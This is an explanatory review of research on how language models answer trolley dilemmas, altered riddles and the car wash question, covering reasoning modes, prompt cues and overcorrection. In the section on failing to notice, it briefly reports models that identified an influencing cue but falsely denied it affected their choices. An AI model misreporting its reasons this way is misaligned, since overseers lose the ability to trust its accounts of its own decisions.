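In 2025 Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl reported that o1-mini gave more utilitarian answers than GPT-4o, and asked whether better reasoning makes models more utilitarian. o1-mini favored pulling the lever in 99.2% of its answers, compared with 41.5% for GPT-4o. They also tested the footbridge dilemma, in which the only way to save the five is to push a large person off a bridge into the trolley's path. o1-mini favored pushing in 40.1% of its answers, compared with 0% for GPT-4o.

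Himmelreich (2026), in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, repeated the experiment with two ordinary models, GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini, and two reasoning models, o3 and o3-mini. OpenAI had retired o1-mini by then. The prompt from the 2025 study names the trolley problem without describing it, asks "Should I pull the lever?" and requires a yes or no and the number of deaths. Himmelreich also tried three other wordings, running each 100 times per model. One reversed the order of "Yes or No", one described the whole scenario, and one asked whether the action was morally permissible.

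On the trolley problem, only 14% of GPT-4o's answers to the original wording were yes, while 69% were refusals or discussions without a clear verdict. All of its answers were yes when the prompt described the scenario, and 99% were yes when the question was about permissibility. For the reasoning models and GPT-4o-mini, 86–100% of answers were yes under all four wordings. The apparent gap between GPT-4o and o1-mini therefore seems to come mainly from GPT-4o's responses to one prompt, not from a difference in moral judgment.

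GPT-4o's answers also varied by date. In an identical test nine days earlier, the same version had answered yes 30% of the time. Himmelreich suspects that OpenAI had changed its safety filters or other software around the model. Such changes can affect a comparison of two model generations even when researchers keep the prompt and each model's version fixed.

On the footbridge dilemma, the reasoning models' results varied much more. Each cell gives the percentages of yes answers, no answers and refusals, in that order. GPT-4o also gave one unclear answer to the original wording.

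| Model | Type | Original wording | Order reversed | Full description | "Morally permissible?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | ordinary | 0, 97, 2 | 0, 100, 0 | 0, 100, 0 | 0, 100, 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | ordinary | 7, 93, 0 | 0, 100, 0 | 0, 100, 0 | 92, 8, 0 |
| o3-mini | reasoning | 2, 12, 86 | 2, 46, 52 | 71, 29, 0 | 53, 47, 0 |
| o3 | reasoning | 5, 40, 55 | 6, 66, 28 | 43, 27, 30 | 9, 88, 3 |

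With a full description, o3 favored pushing in 43% of its answers and o3-mini in 71%, while the ordinary models never did. This is the best evidence for a shift toward utilitarian answers. But the highest figure in the table, 92%, came from an ordinary model, and o3's figure dropped to 9% when it was asked whether pushing was permissible. Himmelreich considers the footbridge finding partly confirmed and the trolley finding not confirmed.

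The wordings may not all measure the same thing, though. Someone can think pushing is permissible without thinking you should do it, so GPT-4o-mini's answers don't necessarily contradict each other. The permissibility prompt also names the dilemma without describing it, which may explain some of the difference from the described version. The model pairs aren't closely matched either, so even a consistent gap would not isolate the effect of reasoning training.

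### Twenty-seven trolley problems

In *Pull or Not to Pull?*, Ding, Jiang and colleagues (2025) made a broader comparison, giving 14 models 27 scenarios from *Absurd Trolley Problems*, a public collection on which people have cast over 100 million votes. In some scenarios, pulling the lever costs you your life savings, destroys the Mona Lisa or diverts the trolley toward you. The researchers posed each scenario under ten instructions, one neutral and nine based on values such as utilitarianism, fairness or family loyalty. This produced 3,780 decisions, each with an explanation.

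With thinking turned on, Alibaba's Qwen 3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro pulled the lever about 7 percentage points more often. Qwen's rate rose from 59% to 66%, but its decisions didn't come closer to the public's. The 7-point difference is about two of the 27 scenarios if these rates cover only the neutral instruction, or about 19 of 270 decisions if they cover all ten instructions. The instructions had much larger effects, with average rates ranging from 31% under family loyalty to 82% under utilitarianism.

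The paper is unreliable on some other comparisons. It says thinking lowered Claude Sonnet's agreement with the public, but its figures show a rise from 56% to 59%. Its tables are also inconsistent about whether Grok-3 or Grok-3 Mini is the reasoning model. These problems make it hard to trust the general conclusion that reasoning models are more decisive but not closer to human opinion.

Public votes are also a poor way to detect memorized-answer errors. Every model chose to divert the trolley toward itself to save five people, while only 38% of voters made the same choice. The models may have applied the usual rule of saving more lives without considering who would die, or they may have considered it and judged self-sacrifice to be right. Some scenarios have no clear answer. The full printed text of one is "Oh no! You're a reincarnated being who will live forever. What do you do?", and models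 still had to say whether they would pull the lever.

### Thinking off and on in five models

In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, Madur (2026) made a cleaner comparison by testing the same five models with thinking off and on. Each model answered 100 moral questions three times in each mode, and Madur compared the majority verdicts. The last column shows how often a model changed the ethical theory it cited for its answer.

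| Model | Average reasoning tokens | Changed verdicts | Changed theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33 | 1% | 9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 84 | 6% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 532 | 1% | 10% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 912 | 8% | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 2,639 | 9% | 15% |

Thinking rarely changed a verdict, and some of the changes may be due to chance. Within a single mode, a model's three verdicts disagreed on up to 7 of the 100 questions. Madur didn't compare two sets of answers from the same mode to see how many majority verdicts would change without a switch in mode.

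Some models also did little reasoning in the test. Claude averaged 33 reasoning tokens, about a sentence or two, so its stable verdicts provide little evidence about long reasoning. Gemini's "off" setting still allowed minimal thinking, so its comparison is between two low levels of thinking.

Without thinking, all five models gave the same majority verdict on 79 of the 100 questions. With thinking on, they disagreed on four of those 79. On the other 21, the average number of model pairs that agreed rose from 5.4 to 6.7 out of ten, but the study made many comparisons, so this rise could be due to chance. Even a real rise wouldn't necessarily mean better judgment, because these questions have no agreed answers.

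Many of the scenarios are classics, so the agreement may come from models having learned the consensus answers. Madur acknowledges this possibility and that the study can't distinguish it from moral reasoning. Altered versions in which the correct answer changes would help to distinguish the two, but the questions don't include any.

### When ignoring a change improves the score

Madur included changes that should not affect the verdict. Ten dilemmas came in two wordings with the same meaning, and every model gave matching verdicts on at least nine of them, with thinking off or on. Another ten came in three versions that differed in details such as a person's nationality, age or religion. Thinking reduced the number of these dilemmas with inconsistent verdicts from three to one for DeepSeek and from two to one each for GPT-5.5 and Qwen. Claude and Gemini each had one, with thinking off or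 on.

These results are encouraging for fairness, although they depend on only one or two dilemmas per model. They provide little evidence about memorized-answer errors, because a model could get a perfect consistency score by recognizing each dilemma and repeating the standard verdict regardless of the details. Repeating that verdict would be an error on the trolley prompt with dead people.

Other research on the stability of moral judgments has the same limitation. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) used prompts that request small edits to a dilemma, such as removing a background sentence or changing the weather, and that are designed to leave the moral problem unchanged. A test for memorized-answer errors also needs an equally small edit that changes the moral problem. A model should pass only if its verdict changes after that edit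 and stays the same after the others.

### Reasoning and the power of suggestion

A cue in the prompt can also push a model toward one side of a dilemma without altering the dilemma itself. In *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*, Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026) tested such cues on five model families, with reasoning off and on. For Llama, which has no thinking mode, they compared an ordinary prompt with one that asked the model to think step by step.

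Their main task was to choose which of two groups to save from death, such as three men or five women. The procedure had three steps:

1. Ask for a choice without any cue, varying the sizes of the groups and the order of the options.
2. Add a cue that favors one group, such as a statement that the user would prefer to save it.
3. Repeat the test with the same cue favoring the other group.

The cues changed the choice rate by 15 percentage points on average. Repeating the test without a cue changed it by only 1.1 points, so chance can't explain the effect. The researchers also adapted two existing tests. The average change was 17.7 points on BBQ, which measures social bias, and 12.3 points on DailyDilemmas, which covers everyday moral conflicts.

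Reasoning weakened the effect of some cues and strengthened that of others. On the life-saving task, it reduced the effect of user preferences, emotional appeals and role-play by 65% on average. On BBQ, it reduced the effect of these cues by only 5% to 26%. But when the prompt contained three examples of someone saving the smaller group, reasoning more than tripled the examples' influence on both tasks. These changes are in log-odds, so they do not translate directly into percentage points.

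The reasoning texts suggest why, since models often dismissed a user's preference as irrelevant to whose life to save but treated the examples as clues to a hidden rule. When the examples favored right-handed people, Grok identified the pattern and then looked for a reason right-handed people might be more valuable. Claude Opus 4 similarly gave too much weight to an irrelevant percentage in the fruit and game questions by looking for a use for it.

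Someone trying to help a model with an altered dilemma might first show it the original and its solution. If reasoning models treat examples as rules, this could strengthen the memorized answer. Yan and colleagues found that such examples helped somewhat on altered school problems when combined with a warning, so the effect may depend on the prompt's other instructions.

### Failing to notice, or judging otherwise

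A model can give an unexpected verdict because it misses a detail or because it considers the detail but weighs it differently than expected. Blandfort and colleagues found clear cases in which models noticed a cue and shifted their choices away from the option it favored. Without any cue, DeepSeek chose to save six old people over five young ones. When a cue favored the old, DeepSeek chose the young in six of eight attempts. The reasoning in such cases often mentioned fairness or discrimination, so the model apparently treated the cue as pressure to resist.

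The model's answers to follow-up questions were good evidence that it had noticed a cue, but were unreliable on whether the cue had affected its choice. The researchers asked the model about a sample of its choices, including whether anything in the prompt had tried to influence it and whether that had succeeded. In 78% of the cases where a cue had significantly backfired, the model identified the cue but denied that it had affected the choice.

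One of Himmelreich's extra trolley prompts tests more directly whether a model registers a change. It asks "Should I NOT pull the lever?" and offers the answers "Yes, don't pull the lever" and "No, pull the lever". A model that favors pulling should now answer no. o3-mini did so every time and o3 did so in 89% of its answers, with nearly all the rest refusals. GPT-4o answered no 55% of the time and almost never answered yes. But GPT-4o-mini answered yes 91% of the time, as it did for nearly every other version of the question. It probably failed to account for the reversed meaning of the answers, rather than changing its moral view because of the word "not".

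This prompt tests whether a model's answers agree with one another, so scoring it doesn't require deciding whether pulling the lever is right. Both reasoning models passed, but GPT-4o also passed whenever it gave a clear answer, so the result doesn't show that reasoning training is necessary to pass.

A visible chain of thought can provide further evidence. In *MoReBench* (2025), Chiu, Lee and colleagues replaced the reasoning of three open reasoning models with text that argued for a different action, and the models changed their choices in 80.7% to 92.3% of cases. When the replacement text was written by human experts and agreed with the model's position, the choice changed in only 1.3% to 9.3% of cases. The content of the reasoning can therefore strongly affect the choice, although a model's own reasoning may still omit something that influenced its choice.

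For the altered transfusion case, a grader could check whether the reasoning mentions the parents' consent. If the reasoning describes them as refusing, the model has misread the case or replaced it with the original. If the reasoning includes their consent but the answer still recommends overriding a refusal, the model registered the change but didn't use it, as Qwen3 did with the infertile rabbits. Questioning whether the consent was informed may be reasonable, and a grader shouldn't count that as a memorized-answer error.

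## 2026: newer models on riddles with the trick removed

*The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini and colleagues, June 2026) tests models on 30 riddles from the internet, with a few words changed in each so that it still looks like a riddle but needs only a literal answer. The opening example is based on a well-known riddle in which a cowboy arrives in town on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday. The usual answer is that Friday is his horse's name. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, three days after Friday, so there is nothing to explain. Fascendini and colleagues call each altered text a *riddle riddle*, which is a trivialized version in this report's terms.

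In the wording actually tested, the cowboy arrives on Sunday, stays one night and leaves on Monday. In another pair, there are six eggs in a basket, five people take one each, and the question is how one egg can still be there. (The original has six people, and the last one takes the basket with the egg in it.) The set also includes the riddle about the room of lions. Its altered version in *PHANTOM RECALL* had a debatable answer because the description of a fireplace was badly worded. Here the first room is empty, so it is clearly the safe choice.

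### Opposite errors in models and people

Each of nine models answered all 60 texts ten times, in separate conversations. The prompt asked for one definitive answer and a one-sentence explanation. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the answers, and its grades closely matched those of a person who checked 240 of them. The researchers also recruited 100 adults at Princeton University, who each answered three original and three trivialized riddles on paper, with no time limit.

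The models solved 84.9% of the original riddles and 50.7% of the trivialized ones, while people solved 50.5% of the originals and 80.5% of the trivialized ones. Of the models' errors on trivialized riddles, 90.8% involved a trick reading, such as wordplay or an unusual meaning. Some of these errors may not be memorized answers. A model might instead invent a new trick because it treats every riddle as having one, and the grading did not separate these errors from repeats of the original's answer.

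The comparison with people is fairer on the trivialized riddles than on the originals. The researchers excluded the few answers from participants who already knew a riddle, but kept the models' answers even when the models could recite the riddle. The models' high score on the originals is therefore weak evidence that they are better than people at solving new riddles.

### Strict and permissive scoring

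The researchers had planned to accept only one answer per riddle, which they call *strict* scoring, but then found that some riddles have other sensible answers. In one, three girls share an umbrella and none of them gets wet. The official answer is that it isn't raining, but a big umbrella would also explain it. All the percentages above use *permissive* scoring, which accepts such alternatives.

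The scoring rule mattered most for people on the original riddles, where they scored only 36.7% under strict scoring. Their score on the trivialized riddles hardly changed (77.4%). The gap between the models' scores on original and trivialized riddles was somewhat wider under strict scoring, so the main finding doesn't depend on the more generous rule.

Permissive scoring can miss memorized answers, though. In the cowboy riddle, a model gets full credit for answering that Sunday is the horse, since a man could ride a horse called Sunday out of town on a Monday. The answer key also accepts the original's solution for two other trivialized riddles, about a boat full of people and a condemned prisoner. A model can give the old answer to all three without losing a point, so the published scores may slightly understate how often models repeat memorized answers.

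### One model far ahead of the rest

The table shows each model's accuracy under permissive scoring and the share of the 30 originals it could complete almost word for word. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Originals | Trivialized | Originals recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0 | 86.0 | 43 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8 | 57.4 | 10 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 73.5 | 50.7 | 3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 73.4 | 50.4 | 10 |
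| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.3 | 47.0 | 30 |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.3 | 46.1 | 27 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0 | 43.3 | 30 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 78.0 | 39.3 | 30 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7 | 34.6 | 43 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 29 points higher on the trivialized riddles than the next model. The researchers estimate that it looked for a trick in about 3% of them, compared with about 78% for Claude Opus 4.6. Opus scored highest on the original riddles and lowest on the trivialized ones.

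Anthropic's smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, was 23 points behind Opus on the originals and 23 points ahead of it on the trivialized riddles. This looks like inverse scaling, but Anthropic has not disclosed the size of either model, and the two belong to different versions of Claude. With 30 riddles, Wang's rule of thumb gives a standard error of about 9 points for a difference between two models, so Haiku's lead is probably real, though it is also one of the most striking of the many comparisons in the table. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did about as well as the older GPT-4.1.

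### What the models remembered

The recall figures come from the study's completion test, in which each model had to continue a riddle from its first 40%. The researchers chose that cutoff after a pilot because a shorter opening often doesn't identify the riddle, while a longer one leaves little to complete except a stock phrase such as "How is that possible?" They scored each continuation from 0 to 1 based on the longest sequence of words, in order, that it shared with the real ending, and counted a score of at least 0.8 as near-verbatim.

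All nine models could complete the riddle whose answer is an echo, but none could complete some of the others. Models that recalled more of the riddles also solved more of the originals (rank correlation 0.88), though this could just mean that better models are better at both. Comparing individual riddles is more informative, because better recall of a riddle went with more success on the original but lower odds of solving its altered version (odds ratio 0.76).

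That factor applies to an increase of one standard deviation in the similarity score. If a model has an even chance of solving a trivialized riddle, such an increase would lower its chance to about 43%, a modest effect. So memorization of a particular text seems to explain only part of the error, although word-for-word recall is an imperfect measure, since a model can give a riddle's answer without being able to reproduce the exact wording.

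Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 could each recite 43% of the original riddles, yet Gemini solved 86% of the trivialized versions and Opus 35%. A model can evidently memorize a riddle and still answer the altered version as written. The cause of the gap between the two models matters for understanding reasoning training, but there is a problem with how the study describes the models.

### Did any of the models think first?

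Fascendini and colleagues state that none of the nine models used a thinking mode. They also state that they left the models at their default settings, except that they turned thinking off for Qwen3.5 because its long answers kept timing out. These statements conflict for Google's two models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, because users cannot turn thinking off for either one, according to Google Cloud's documentation page *Thinking*.

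According to Google's *Gemini 3 developer guide*, Gemini 3.1 Pro uses the highest of its three thinking levels by default and doesn't offer the "minimal" level available in some other Gemini models. Gemini 2.5 Pro adjusts how long it thinks, up to 8,192 tokens by default, and its thinking budget can't be set below 128 tokens. Google's programming interface returns summaries of the thinking only when a developer asks for them, so the researchers may have seen short answers and mistakenly assumed that the models hadn't reasoned.

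For GPT-5.4, the researchers' statement fits OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.4*, which gives "none" as the default reasoning effort. GPT-5.4 therefore answered without reasoning, while Gemini 3.1 Pro almost certainly reasoned at its highest setting, so the two models should not be ranked on these scores alone.

Thinking could explain Gemini 3.1 Pro's success. It could compare the cowboy's dates before answering, while a model with thinking off had to answer immediately and then justify its answer in one sentence. But Gemini 2.5 Pro also had thinking on, and it scored 47%, no better than several models with thinking off. Perhaps Gemini 2.5 Pro used very few tokens on these short questions, or perhaps Gemini 3.1 Pro had better training. The study doesn't report how many tokens either model used.

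GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5 got their low scores with their thinking modes off, so those scores can't show that reasoning fails to prevent the error. Running the same 60 texts on Gemini 3.1 Pro at its low and high thinking levels, and on GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 with thinking off and on, would help to settle whether reasoning prevents it.

In an informal rerun of the *Misguided Attention* prompts on models from around the end of 2025, Gemini 3 Flash scored highest, and DeepSeek-V3.2 with thinking off did about as well as Moonshot's Kimi K2 with thinking on. Timeouts lowered the scores of some open models, so the rerun is weak evidence about whether thinking helped them.

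### Walk or drive to the car wash

Another question asks whether someone who needs to wash their car should walk or drive to a car wash 50 meters away. The answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. The question spread on social media in February 2026 after a user showed four chat assistants all recommending a walk, according to *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026).

The car wash question involves a conflict similar to the one in altered puzzles. Models are trained on a lot of advice to walk short distances, but that advice doesn't apply here because the car has to be at the car wash. Answering "walk" is not a memorized-answer error, though, because the question isn't an altered version of a famous puzzle.

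In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich put the question to each model ten times through Opper, a company that sells access to many models. The models had to choose "walk" or "drive" and give a reason. Only five chose "drive" every time: Grok-4, Claude Opus 4.6 and three Gemini models (2.0 Flash Lite, 3 Flash and 3 Pro). Another 33 never chose it. Of 10,000 people who answered the same question through a survey company, 71.5% said "drive".

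The list includes three pairs of related models in which one has reasoning in its name or description. These are their correct answers out of ten:

| Company and model line | Ordinary version | Reasoning version |
|---|---|---|
| xAI, Grok 4.1 | 0 | 8 |
| Moonshot, Kimi K2 | 0 | 2 |
| Perplexity, Sonar Pro | 4 | 0 |

The difference for Grok is much too large to be due to chance, but the difference for Kimi could easily be. Sonar Pro's four correct answers deserve little credit because the reasoning behind them didn't involve where the car is. The reasoning was that walking burns calories, producing food to replace them causes pollution, and driving is therefore cleaner.

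GPT-5 answered correctly seven times, and the later GPT-5.2 never did. Wunderlich used each company's default settings, and according to OpenAI, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 default to no reasoning, so the drop may be due more to that default than to the model. In *The Carwash Test*, a blog post by chorrocks, Claude Opus 4.6 answered correctly once with extended thinking and once without. The same model, apparently without thinking, failed nearly two-thirds of the trivialized riddles, so passing this one question is a poor guide to how a model handles altered texts.

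### A prompt that works until it gets longer

A model can do better on the car wash question if the prompt makes it state the goal first. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 twenty times under each of six conditions. It never answered the bare question correctly. With a prompt to write out the situation, task, action and result, it scored 85%. With facts about the car, such as its model and where it was parked, it scored only 30%.

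The benefit can disappear when the same instructions are part of a longer prompt. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 got the question right in all 100 trials with the four-part instructions alone. Two longer prompts written for a real product included the same instructions, and the model was right in 0 of 20 trials with one and 6 of 20 with the other. A fix that works when a company tests it on the question alone may therefore do nothing in its actual chatbot.

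Neither experiment included a question whose right answer is "walk", so a prompt that simply makes a model favor driving would look like a success. Li and colleagues set out to correct this weakness.

### When the car can stay at home

If someone is going to the car wash to buy a gift card instead of to wash a car, walking makes sense. A model that answers "drive" to both questions has not understood the first, even though it answered it correctly. Li and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of everyday questions in which a small edit removes a hidden requirement, such as replacing a couch with a lamp that a person can carry. Five people judged each version, and the researchers kept only the pairs where the edit clearly reversed the sensible choice.

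They score a model by subtracting one percentage from another. The first is how often it makes the more demanding choice, such as driving, when the requirement applies. The second is how often it makes that choice when the requirement doesn't apply. A model that always says "drive" gets 100 − 100 = 0. These are the results for some of the ten models, in percent and percentage points:

| Model | Demanding choice when required | Demanding choice when not required | Difference |
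|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99 | 12 | 88 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 96 | 12 | 84 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99 | 17 | 83 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 | 18 | 82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92 | 31 | 61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80 | 39 | 41 |
| Human raters | 96 | 10 | 87 |

Opus 4.6 is perfect in the first column but does worse than R1, a reasoning model from early 2025, in the second. The human figures are probably a little too high, because the researchers used the same people's ratings to choose the questions. As in the riddle study, the models ran on their default reasoning settings, so GPT-5.4 again answered with reasoning off and Gemini 3.1 Pro with it on.

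Most models rarely missed a requirement, except when an object had to be at the destination, as in the car wash question. GPT-5.4 chose correctly in only 47% of its answers to those items. Asking the models to think step by step changed the difference score by about one point or less in each of the four models tested this way, including GPT-5.4. This doesn't show what effect GPT-5.4's own thinking mode would have had.

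Li and colleagues also compared the probabilities that seven open models gave to "walk" and "drive". Their score, log *p*(walk) − log *p*(drive), is positive when the model favors walking. With the car wash 100 meters away, six of the seven models favored walking in every wording. Their average scores ranged from +2.2 to +13.8, or from odds of about 9 to 1 in favor of walking to about a million to 1. The scores didn't rise or fall steadily with model size, which ranged from 4 to 120 billion parameters.

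The researchers then varied the distance from 10 meters to 100 kilometers. A model that took account of the car should prefer driving at every distance, but all seven favored driving gradually more as the distance grew, much as they did when the trip was to a coffee shop. The six that had failed began to favor driving only somewhere between 200 meters and 3 kilometers. The largest model, GPT-OSS-120B, answered correctly at 100 meters, but its preference for driving also varied with distance. Its preference for walking was weak even for a coffee shop 10 meters away, so the added effect of the word "car" was enough to make it favor driving.

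### Harder traps of the same kind

For *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) built 1,145 questions that ask for a calculation or a plan that cannot work, such as refueling a battery-electric car at a gas station. Claude Opus 4.7 did best of the 12 models they tested. It pointed out the problem and declined to produce the plan in 54.8% of cases, compared with 45.5% for GPT-5.5.

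These figures don't estimate how often the models fail in ordinary use, because the researchers first gave each question to a strong reasoning model, kept questions it failed, and rewrote many of those it passed to hide the problem better. The selection may also favor some models over others. DeepSeek-R1 scored 23.8% here and DeepSeek V4 Pro 14.4%, although V4 Pro was slightly ahead of R1 on the paired questions from Li and colleagues.

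In many of the failures, the model had noticed the problem. GLM-5.1, from the Chinese company Zhipu, recognized the problem but went along with the plan anyway in 44% of its answers, and avoided the trap in only 27%. Qwen3 did something similar with the infertile rabbits in ReasoningTrap, but there it could fall back on a famous solution. These traps have no famous solution, so memorized puzzles can't be the only reason models notice a fact and then fail to use it.

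### Published answers and the newest models

Once a puzzle is public, a model can learn the answer instead of working it out. Wunderlich's results are fairly safe from this. The company published them on February 19, four days after the social media post that made the question famous, which left almost no time to train any of the 53 models on it. Gemini 3 Flash answered correctly every time, and Google gives its knowledge cutoff as January 2025, more than a year before the post.

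Gemini 3.1 Pro has the same cutoff, so it is unlikely to have read the trivialized riddles before scoring 86% on them. It could still have learned from older altered puzzles, such as the *Misguided Attention* prompts. Companies can also add newer material later in training, which a cutoff date may not reflect.

Published answers are more likely to affect later tests. Li and colleagues ran their tests in July 2026, five months after the car wash question spread, and they acknowledge that this may have raised some scores. Their paired questions partly protect against this, because a model that has only learned to answer "drive" will also wrongly say it about the gift card. Models with web access can look up the answer even if they weren't trained on it. Opper publishes several models' replies to the question, and one model supports its choice by citing the models that passed the published test.

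The riddles are now public too, with a full answer key for both versions. Training on them could raise a model's score without helping it much on unfamiliar riddles, as Nezhurina and colleagues found with the Alice problem. Anyone who tests a later model on the 30 trivialized riddles should also write some new ones. Applying the completion test to the altered texts would help too, since a model that can finish them word for word has probably read them.

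None of these studies of altered riddles or hidden requirements covers GPT-6, Claude Fable 5 or Gemini 4. *Puzzling-Bench* (November 2026) tests the newer GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 on puzzles written by people, but it measures whether a model can solve a puzzle, not whether it notices that someone has changed a famous one. Scores from earlier models are a poor substitute because they can change quickly from one version to the next. With thinking on, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 47% of the trivialized riddles and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 86%.

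## When models treat a genuine classic as a trick question

*Overcorrection* is the error of treating an original puzzle as an altered one. For example, a model given the original Monty Hall problem might answer that switching makes no difference, as if the host had opened a door at random.

A model has not overcorrected if it checks whether a puzzle is a variant and then answers correctly, or if it points out a real gap in the puzzle. For example, some retellings of the Monty Hall problem omit the condition that the host knows where the car is, and without it the usual answer doesn't follow.

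### Two errors that look similar

A model can invent a trick because it fails to notice that a riddle has been altered. Fascendini and colleagues found that models read a trick into trivialized riddles in 49.7% of their answers. This can look like excessive suspicion, but the models were treating altered riddles like ordinary ones, and would have done better if they had been more alert to changes.

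Input distrust can also lead a model back to the original puzzle, when it notices a real change but takes it for a mistake. Jang and colleagues describe a question with an explicit statement that it is not a Tower of Hanoi problem, the puzzle about moving a stack of disks between three pegs. The model decided the statement was a typo and solved the Tower of Hanoi anyway.

| Text | What the model assumes | Error |
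|---|---|---|
| Original | Someone has changed it | Overcorrection |
| Altered, with the trick removed | It still has a trick | Invented trick |
| Altered | The change is a typo | Input distrust |

Warning a model that people often alter famous puzzles might stop it from inventing tricks, but might also make it doubt an unaltered one.

### Suspicion and discrimination

If a test contains only altered puzzles, a model that treats every classic as altered will always be right about that. For example, when the strict prompt from Mukhopadhyay and colleagues raised scores on altered puzzles, the models may have read more carefully, or they may just have become more likely to treat any puzzle as altered.

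*Signal detection theory*, a method for analyzing decisions based on uncertain evidence, separates these two possibilities. Applied here, it assumes that every puzzle gives a model some evidence that it has been altered, and that altered versions give more on average. The model treats a puzzle as altered when the evidence passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more alterations but also causes more false alarms. Reading more carefully widens the gap in evidence between altered versions and originals, so the model can catch more alterations without more false alarms.

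Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model notices 40% of alterations and wrongly suspects 5% of originals. Suppose also that the evidence is normally distributed with the same spread for both kinds of puzzle, and let z(p) be the value that has a share p of the standard normal distribution below it.

1. The distance between the two distributions is d′ = z(0.40) − z(0.05) = −0.253 + 1.645 = 1.392.
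2. An instruction makes the model more suspicious without improving its reading. The threshold falls, but d′ stays the same.
3. The model now notices 70% of alterations, and z(0.70) = 0.524. For originals, the corresponding value is therefore 0.524 − 1.392 = −0.868.
4. The share of the normal curve below −0.868 is about 0.193, so the model now wrongly suspects about 19% of originals.

A different instruction might raise detection to 70% while false suspicion stays at 5%. The distance would then be 0.524 + 1.645 = 2.169, which is a real gain in discrimination. The table compares the two instructions on 1,000 puzzles, of which 100 are altered.

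| | No instruction | More suspicion | Better discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alterations noticed | 40% | 70% | 70% |
| Originals wrongly suspected | 5% | 19.3% | 5% |
| Alterations missed, out of 100 | 60 | 30 | 30 |
| Originals suspected, out of 900 | 45 | 174 | 45 |
| Total mistakes | 105 | 204 | 75 |

Both instructions look equally good on the altered puzzles alone, but the first nearly doubles the number of mistakes on the full set. It reduces total mistakes only if more than about a third of the puzzles are altered, which may be true of a benchmark but is unlikely among the questions people ordinarily ask a chatbot.

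Real models may not fit these curves, and a model can treat an original puzzle as a possible trick question and still answer it correctly. The 19% therefore illustrates the trade-off and is not a prediction.

### Few direct examples

No published study appears to count overcorrection, and the direct evidence is mostly anecdotal. In *Stump the AI*, an undated thread on the Straight Dope message board, a user gave Claude a question about a game show and told it to parse the wording carefully. Claude replied that this was "NOT the standard Monty Hall problem statement".

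Claude had a point, although this sounds like overcorrection. The question said that the host "offers door 2" without saying that he opens a losing door first. The instruction to read carefully may have helped Claude notice the omission.

Well-documented cases of this error on the standard trolley problem or surgeon riddle are hard to find, and they would also be hard to score. A model could legitimately answer the original surgeon riddle by saying that the boy has two fathers, so only its explanation would show whether it had mistaken the riddle for an altered version. Either verdict is defensible in the trolley problem, so a grader would have to look for a false statement about the text, such as a claim that the five people are already dead.

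The best experimental evidence comes from the Chinese school problems of Yan and colleagues, where a warning to take each problem literally sharply lowered Gemini 2.0 Pro's score on the originals. Gemini treated the questions as flawed rather than as altered classics, so this isn't quite overcorrection.

### What the scores on originals rule out

A model that mistakes an original puzzle for an altered one will usually answer it wrong, so its error rate on originals is a rough upper limit on how often it makes this mistake. On the 97 original puzzles from Malek and colleagues, o3 got about 12% wrong and Gemini 2.5 Pro about 6%, though some of those errors presumably had other causes.

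The limit is looser for riddles. The nine models that Fascendini and colleagues tested gave literal answers to the original riddles about 17% of the time. Some of those models may have assumed the riddle had no trick, but others may have looked for one and not found it. Gemini 3.1 Pro did well on both the originals and the trivialized versions, so suspicion alone can't explain its success.

These limits apply to plain prompts that give a model no particular reason to expect an alteration. A chatbot may also have instructions from a *system prompt*, a text that the company adds before the user's first message. At least one company has used its system prompt to address altered puzzles.

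### Anthropic's instruction about classic puzzles

Anthropic publishes the system prompts for its Claude apps. According to Anthropic's *System Prompts*, the instruction about puzzles is older than Claude 3.7 Sonnet and disappeared with Claude 4:

| Model | Date of prompt | Relevant instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | November 22, 2024 | Write out the constraints of a familiar puzzle, quoting the user's message for each |
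| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | February 24, 2025 | Quote every constraint or premise of a classic puzzle word for word, to check that it isn't a new variant |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 22, 2025 | Nothing about puzzles, but check for a false statement or presupposition if uncertain |

The reason given in the 2024 prompt was that Claude "can accidentally overlook minor changes to well-known puzzles". In an undated copy of Anthropic's *System Prompts*, the later prompts for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 contain no instruction about puzzles either.

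The instruction in the invented example should work more like the one that improves discrimination, because it asks Claude to quote the premises without presuming that the puzzle has changed. Quoting puts the puzzle's wording into Claude's answer, where it can affect the words that follow. If the puzzle is an original, the quotations would confirm that nothing has changed. This is conjecture, because Anthropic gives no results with and without the instruction. A model can also quote a premise and then fail to use it, as Qwen3 did with the infertile rabbits.

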